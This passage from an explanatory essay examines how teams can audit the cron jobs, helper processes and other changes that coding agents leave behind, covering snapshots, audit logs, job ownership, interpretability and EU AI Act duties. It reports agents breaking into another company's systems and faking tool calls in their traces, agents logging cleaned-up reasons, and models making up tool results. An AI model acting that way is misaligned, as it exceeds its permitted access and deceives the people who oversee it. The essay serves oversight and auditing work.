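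But a turn can leave nothing to recover and still be the one an auditor most needs to see. Crab would miss or lose several things:

- **Changes on other machines.** The command that installed the cron entry over SSH changed the build server. On the laptop, it left at most a line in SSH's list of known servers.
- **Temporary activity.** A script could read a password file, send the contents away and delete itself within one turn.
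- **The agent's own process.** When the harness runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't track its memory, because it would then have to save the harness after nearly every turn.
- **Earlier changes.** Crab clears its list of file changes after each snapshot.

Wu and colleagues mention security auditing as a possible use of their approach but don't test it. To adapt Crab for auditing, a team would have to save each turn's list before clearing it, record outgoing network connections, and keep the temporary events that Crab deliberately ignores. The result would be similar to AgentSpy or AgentLoupe, but would also take snapshots.

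Snapshots also give an auditor more to look after. Crabbox, a tool that runs commands on leased machines, warns that its full-disk snapshots include logs and credentials. Users can't delete snapshots stored with Cloudflare, which expire 30 days after they were created or last restored.

Claude Code's built-in undo function is a much weaker source of evidence. Anthropic says the function doesn't track files changed by shell commands and usually misses subagents' edits. By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one.

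*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real agent runs. Only 19 describe a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint fully worked in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing changes fully worked in 1 of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it. Logs had the best results, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could read them and repair the damage themselves.

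These aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. They do suggest that a good log helps with recovery, which is a stronger reason to keep one than the hope that snapshots will also serve as an audit record.

#### Effects on outside services

Restoring a snapshot of a sandbox can't reverse a change to someone else's database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records how to undo each change. The system sends calls to outside services through a proxy. Before the agent changes a database, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the change touched. To undo the changes, the system reverses them one by one, starting with the latest. It blocks any request that it can't undo.

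This would also make a good audit record, because it lists each database change alongside the old data. In the researchers' tests on system and database administration, managing state this way added 1% to 3% to completion time.

The prototype handles only SQL databases, and its guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague corrected a row after the agent's edit, undoing the edit could erase the correction. No proxy can unsend an email. It can only block the email beforehand, which doesn't help when the task is to send emails. Hapuarachchi found no harness or similar product in practical use that could reverse an agent's completed changes to outside services.

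### An owner, a purpose and an expiry date

Some things, including the nightly refresh, have to outlast the agent's session. A team can require a short record of each one's owner, purpose and expiry date. The auditor then starts with a list of what should exist and whom to ask about each item.

The owner should be a team, because people leave. Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks make this difficult because each task belongs to one user's account and isn't shared with teammates. Anything a task does through the user's GitHub or Slack connection appears under the user's name. If sam had scheduled the refresh this way, the colleague might have found sam's commits but no shared entry for the job.

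A job's stated purpose should let a stranger decide whether the job is still needed. "Rebuild the dataset for the weekly sales report" works because anyone can find out whether the report still exists, but "refresh the dataset" is too vague.

Asking users for an end date probably won't work. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* argues that people who want a recurring job expect to keep needing it, so they will tell the agent to leave it running. They may also not know where the agent put it, because they never had to learn the system.

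Default expiry dates leave less to audit. Anthropic sets one for recurring jobs that Claude Code schedules within a session. A recurring job runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself. Users who need it for longer have to recreate it or use one of Anthropic's more permanent schedulers.

Seven days would be far too short for the refresh, and automatic deletion can be dangerous. A database backup that quietly expires is worse than a forgotten job that posts to an empty chat channel. It is safer to warn the owner and then pause the job instead of deleting it. Backups should be exempt from the pause, but someone should still be asked to renew them. People can also start approving renewals without thinking, as they do with permission prompts. An owner with 200 jobs will probably renew them all at once, so the request should at least show when each job last succeeded.

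The rule works best where software can enforce it. Cloud providers let teams label most resources, and many let an administrator block new ones that lack the required labels. Cron has no such check, but on many Linux systems an administrator can restrict who may use the `crontab` command, so that ordinary accounts can add jobs only through the declared files. These controls don't check whether a label is true, so an agent can still enter a false purpose.

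### The nightly refresh under these rules

Suppose sam asks for the same nightly refresh at a company that follows all four approaches. The agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the project, some sample data and no login for the build server. Snapshots let it go back if an experiment goes wrong. It opens a pull request that contains `refresh.sh`, a definition of the helper process and a description of the job, in a format the team has chosen:

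```
name: dataset-refresh
owner: data-team
purpose: rebuild the dataset for the weekly sales report
requested_in: agent-run-17
runs_on: build-server
schedule: "0 2 * * *"
command: /srv/refresh.sh
needs: file-collector
expires: 2027-03-01
```

After a person approves the pull request, deployment software installs the job and the helper with its own credentials. The team deletes the sandbox and keeps the session log. The colleague who arrives a month later has a much easier search:

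| Item | Originally | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cron entry | Only on the build server, under sam's name | In the repository, with an owner and a link to the agent run |
| Helper process | Running on the cloud machine with no recorded parent | Declared as `file-collector`, which the job lists as a requirement |
| Cloud machine's address | Separate copies in `~/.zshrc` and the cron entry | One declared value |
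| Packages the agent tried out | Possibly still on the laptop | Gone with the sandbox |
| Agent's access to the servers | Sam's login | None |

The reviewer can also see the scheduled hour. If the agent had written `0 14 * * *`, the mistake would appear in the diff, but someone would still have to notice it.

A company could instead have an agent do the refresh itself each night. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives a nightly data sync as an example of a job for scheduled agents, and Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* says that users can inspect the run history. That history would be better than cron's, but the company would have a new agent session to audit every night, whereas a fixed script needs a new review only when someone changes it.

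Even under these rules, people or software still have to inspect:

- **The pull request**, including whether the job needs the helper and whether the helper has more access than it needs.
- **The real machines**, for drift and for anything the declared files don't cover, such as a user's own cron table.
- **Each night's result.** The right script can run at the right time and still produce a bad dataset.
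- **Outside services** that the agent or the script contacted.
- **The expiry date**, before the job stops or someone renews it without looking.
- **Sam's laptop**, if sam also runs agents there.
- **The deployment software.** It can now change both servers, so anyone who controls it, or can approve their own pull requests, has at least as much power over them as the original agent had.

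## Is this an unsolved problem or ordinary systems administration?

Most of the rules used to tidy up the nightly refresh are older than coding agents. Administrators already used separate accounts, expiry dates and reviews of configuration files when people typed every command. So auditing an agent's environment may need no new research, and companies may only have to apply practices they already know.

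### The case that known practice is enough

Agents leave behind the same things that people do. A contractor who set up the nightly refresh by hand could have left the same cron entry, helper and undocumented line in `~/.zshrc` before moving to another job. Companies have long dealt with this by monitoring network traffic and sending logs to a machine that the person under scrutiny can't alter. They also give each account only the access it needs (least privilege) and have someone approve and record each change before it goes live (change control).

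In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the blogger Vivek Haldar blames a lack of basic systems and harness engineering for the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most commentary treated it instead as a story about agents going "rogue". Haldar points out that the agents put fake tool calls in their traces to make it look as if they had solved their tasks legitimately. He recommends an append-only record, made independently and stored where the agent can't write, because "the subject of an audit cannot also control the audit log." He also recommends standard monitoring of the traffic into and out of the sandboxes.

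Here is what the colleague could learn about the nightly refresh from Haldar's two remedies, together with least privilege and change control:

| Practice | What the colleague could learn | What would stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, append-only log | Which command installed the cron entry | Whether the engineer's request also covered the helper |
| Network monitoring | When the laptop connected to each server | What the agent did there, since SSH encrypts its traffic |
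| Least privilege | Which machines the agent could not have changed | What it did on the others |
| Change control | Who approved the job, and for what purpose | Anything the agent set up without asking |

That would answer most of the colleague's questions. Few teams follow all four practices for their agents, and Haldar is right that companies should start with them.

The incident only partly supports him. OpenAI's security tools reported a network scan before the break-in, but the staff on call let the run continue. More monitoring would have produced more alerts, and someone would still have had to interpret them.

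The word "independently" matters most in Haldar's remedy, because an append-only log or a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes from later changes, even if it's false.

### The case that something is missing

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that agent systems need a property that ordinary monitoring doesn't provide. They call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to decide whether it complied with policy and who or what was responsible. They write the result of an audit as a list of five parts:

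V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Meaning | In the nightly refresh |
|---|---|---|
| s | The action | The agent installs the cron entry |
| c | Its context | The engineer's request, and any blocked or failed attempts |
| ν | Whether it complied with a stated policy | Whether it broke a rule that scheduled jobs need approval |
| r | The chain of responsibility | Sam, the agent and the `crontab` program |
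| σ | The protection on the record | None, append-only, hash-chained or signed |

Sometimes the auditor can't fill in ν. Nian and colleagues call a case undecidable if the rule depends on information that no relevant step recorded. Suppose the company requires approval for scheduled jobs, but its log has no field for approvals. The log can't show whether sam's job complied, however many entries it has. They make the same point to people who think existing dashboards are enough, since a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but leave out approvals and callers' identities.

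The formal definition turns these parts into measurements, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and sets a threshold for each. Nian and colleagues don't say how to choose the thresholds, so a team can't yet use the definition to pass or fail a real system.

Nian and colleagues' evidence that the gap exists is weaker than the framework. They report that a scan of the code of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% of all the findings involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers acknowledge that these findings don't directly measure auditability, but argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That's plausible, but a program with a dangerously open shell tool could still log every command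 correctly. Several of the six projects are academic rather than commercial, and some of the researchers built the scanner themselves.

Another of their experiments arguably supports the other side. Aegis, which they also built, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 test attacks, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. If keeping good records adds so little delay, much of the gap is engineering that hasn't been done yet. But Nian and colleagues haven't yet audited a deployed system from start to finish, so it's unclear how well the pieces work together.

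Other researchers describe gaps of their own:

- *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls it "almost entirely open" whether anyone besides the party that produced a trace can trust it. The survey found no standard level of assurance across the systems it covered.
- *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, counts 88 works on audit and calls the research sparse and shallow. It explains that if nobody records where a piece of state came from, an auditor can later inspect only its current value. The colleague has exactly this problem with the cron table.
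- Seyedkazemi Ardebili considers the basic questions after an incident "mostly unanswerable" with conventional tools, but has a recorder, NovaFabric, to promote.

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines about 512,000 lines of source code from one version of the product. The paper concludes that it "remains an open design question" which logging and oversight features coding agents should expose as regulation arrives. Claude Code's transcripts let people audit its permission decisions internally, but not yet in the forms that outside reviewers may expect.

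An open design question isn't necessarily a hard research problem. Engineers know how to export a list of permission decisions, but nobody has settled which ones a customer or regulator should see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers build the logging, that the organisations using the agents configure and protect it, and that whoever coordinates several agents keep their records consistent. A team would still need to choose the format and decide how long to keep the records.

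### What exactly is unsolved?

People who call the problem unsolved may mean that records are incomplete, that nobody can tell who or what took an action, that nobody can understand the records, or that nobody can establish intent. Completing the records and attributing actions look largely like engineering problems, at least on machines the company controls. Understanding the records and establishing intent are harder, and better logging alone won't solve either problem.

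#### Completeness

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out scientific research, explains why a provenance graph may differ from what actually ran. The graph omits steps taken outside the harness, such as a manual edit. An agent may also log a cleaned-up reason for an action while its internal state is different.

Records that leave out steps are an old problem, and operating-system logging catches many of the missing steps. But if an agent gives a cleaned-up reason for what it did, process logs can't reveal the real one, because they don't record intent.

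Even when work is recorded carefully, it's hard to prove that nothing is missing. Nian and colleagues point out that their measure of coverage doesn't distinguish a phase of work that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Marking the start and end of each phase may help, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an open measurement problem.

A record made late can also look more complete than it is. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant, explains that the software fingerprints its specialist agents' files when it collects them, which may be some time after the agents wrote them. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since collection.

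Many developers don't release even the records they could. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Some of the other teams may keep good private records, so these figures are better evidence about outside checking than about internal audits.

#### Attribution

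Giving each agent its own account and certificate can show which one logged in, and this needs no research. Indirect effects, such as a process that a script starts weeks later, are harder to trace. AgentLoupe's labels could help, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

Delegation causes similar trouble. If sam's agent hands a task to another agent, which uses a third-party plugin to call an outside service, the service may record only the last caller. Aegis has the same weakness. How to record the whole chain without making every agent framework adopt one format is an open problem, according to Nian and colleagues.

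They also tested a way to identify agents after the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, the reported attribution rate was only 22% to 24%. The method is of little use for the nightly refresh, because one cron entry is probably too short to carry a reliable signal.

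#### Comprehension

A complete record can still be hard to follow. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) describes a long run in which an agent searched for mathematical results. The platform saved prompts, messages and tool calls, and the agent kept a list of its approaches and their status. These records were enough to reconstruct the work, but finding out which approaches had advanced, failed or been dropped still took substantial review. The agent repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it. It also proposed a new bound that does not appear in the final result because a stronger one already existed.

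Administrators have long had more logs than they can read, so they search for known signs of trouble, such as repeated failed logins or a full disk. This works less well for finding out why an agent did something unusual, because nobody knows in advance what to search for.

*LEDGER* (2026) proposes a graph that links each claim in an agent's output to the work and evidence behind it. A reviewer could go straight from the claim "the nightly refresh is in place" to the relevant commands. This should save a lot of reading, but it would be less useful for finding a helper process that the agent never mentioned.

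Which part of the work people see also matters. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which people guided a coding agent after seeing only its output, and the agent never completed a full task. The bugs were in the code and its internal state, which those people couldn't see. When the researchers made the code visible, the agent again made progress towards a working solution.

#### Intent

An auditor may want to know what the user meant or why the agent acted as it did. Software can check a rule like "scheduled jobs need approval", but a rule like "set up only what the request implies" takes judgment to apply. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check and leave the others as an open problem.

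A manager has to make the same judgment about a contractor's work, but can phone the contractor, who may remember the job. If the colleague asks an agent a month later, its answer depends on which records survive, and it may give a convincing reason that wasn't the real one.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes having agents record their reasons as they work. Software would then compare the tool calls an agent reports with an independent log. If the agent says it is ruling out a fault in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, the software can check that it used a DNS tool. Experts would rate a random sample of 50 steps to judge whether the stated intentions are correct. But an agent's actions can match its stated reason even if it had a different one.

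### Would it help to look inside the model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its output, often by examining the intermediate numbers it computes. In principle, their methods could reveal a reason that the agent left out of its log.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) finds that current interpretability methods come mainly from work on static models and have limitations when applied to agents. An agent makes many decisions in sequence, and each depends on earlier results, stored memory and sometimes other agents, so an explanation of one output covers only a small part of a run. Zhu and colleagues want developers to build interpretability into the whole system, from choosing goals to evaluating results.

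Ding and colleagues describe a more specific use. Sometimes a model makes up a tool's result without calling the tool. One detector looks for this and other tool-calling errors in the model's internal activity, with an accuracy in the mid-eighties. That sounds good, but made-up calls may be rare. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 tool calls are fake, and that the detector is right 85% of the time for both real and fake calls:

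fake calls caught = 10 × 0.85 = 8.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.15 ≈ 1,499

Only about one alarm in 177 would be correct. For a command such as `crontab`, a reliable process log is much better evidence, because it shows whether the program started.

For questions about intent, the model's internals might be more useful:

| Question | Records from the machines | The model's internals |
|---|---|---|
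| Did the agent install the cron entry? | Can show it directly | Can suggest at most that it tried |
| Does the entry still exist? | Can show it directly | Can't show it |
| Why did it choose 2 p.m. instead of 2 a.m.? | Can show that the hour conflicts with the request | Might show whether the model misunderstood the request |
| Was it trying to deceive anyone? | Can show suspicious actions, such as deleting a log | Might show signs even when the actions look innocent |

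The last column uses the word "might" because no study described here has answered such questions reliably for a coding agent. A company that uses Claude Code or Codex also normally has no access to the model's internals, so it would depend on the provider. The provider would need to have saved the relevant activity, or to run the same model again on exactly the same input.

Machine records and explanations of the model's decisions can't replace each other. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't show that somebody edited `refresh.sh` two weeks later, and people might not be able to tell a mistake from deception using machine logs alone, however complete. In this case, the machine records matter more, because the colleague can decide whether to keep a cron job without knowing the agent's motives.

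### What does EU law require?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles are especially relevant to audits:

- Article 12 requires these systems to generate logs automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively and intervene.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs.

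*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act requires outcomes, such as traceability, but doesn't prescribe a technical design. A provider could therefore use hash chains, but doesn't have to.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they start on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products under Annex I. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties. It took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October, only one was out, on quality management, so companies still lack an official standard for logging.

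It is unclear how many coding agents the high-risk rules will cover. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that classification depends on what people use an agent for, not how it works. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, but not software development in general. It probably doesn't cover an agent that only refreshes a sales dataset.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A coding agent that can run any command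 could also sort job applications, so its marketing and instructions might determine whether the high-risk rules apply.

A customer can also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a company that makes a general agent high-risk by adapting it for hiring becomes its provider under the Act. For products, however, the July amendment narrows the definition of a "safety component" and excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience. This will probably keep many coding agents out of that category.

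Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says an agent typically contains at least one such model. A voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable models includes assessing risks such as loss of control and testing models with tools attached. These rules apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and wouldn't give the colleague a log of the build server.

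Even the high-risk rules might not help much with the nightly 2 a.m. refresh, because they require logs of the AI system's operation and the refresh doesn't use AI. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight rules poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

More logging can also create a legal problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a log may contain the data it is supposed to protect. A company that saves every prompt and command to satisfy Article 12 may be collecting personal data, which it must then handle under data-protection law.
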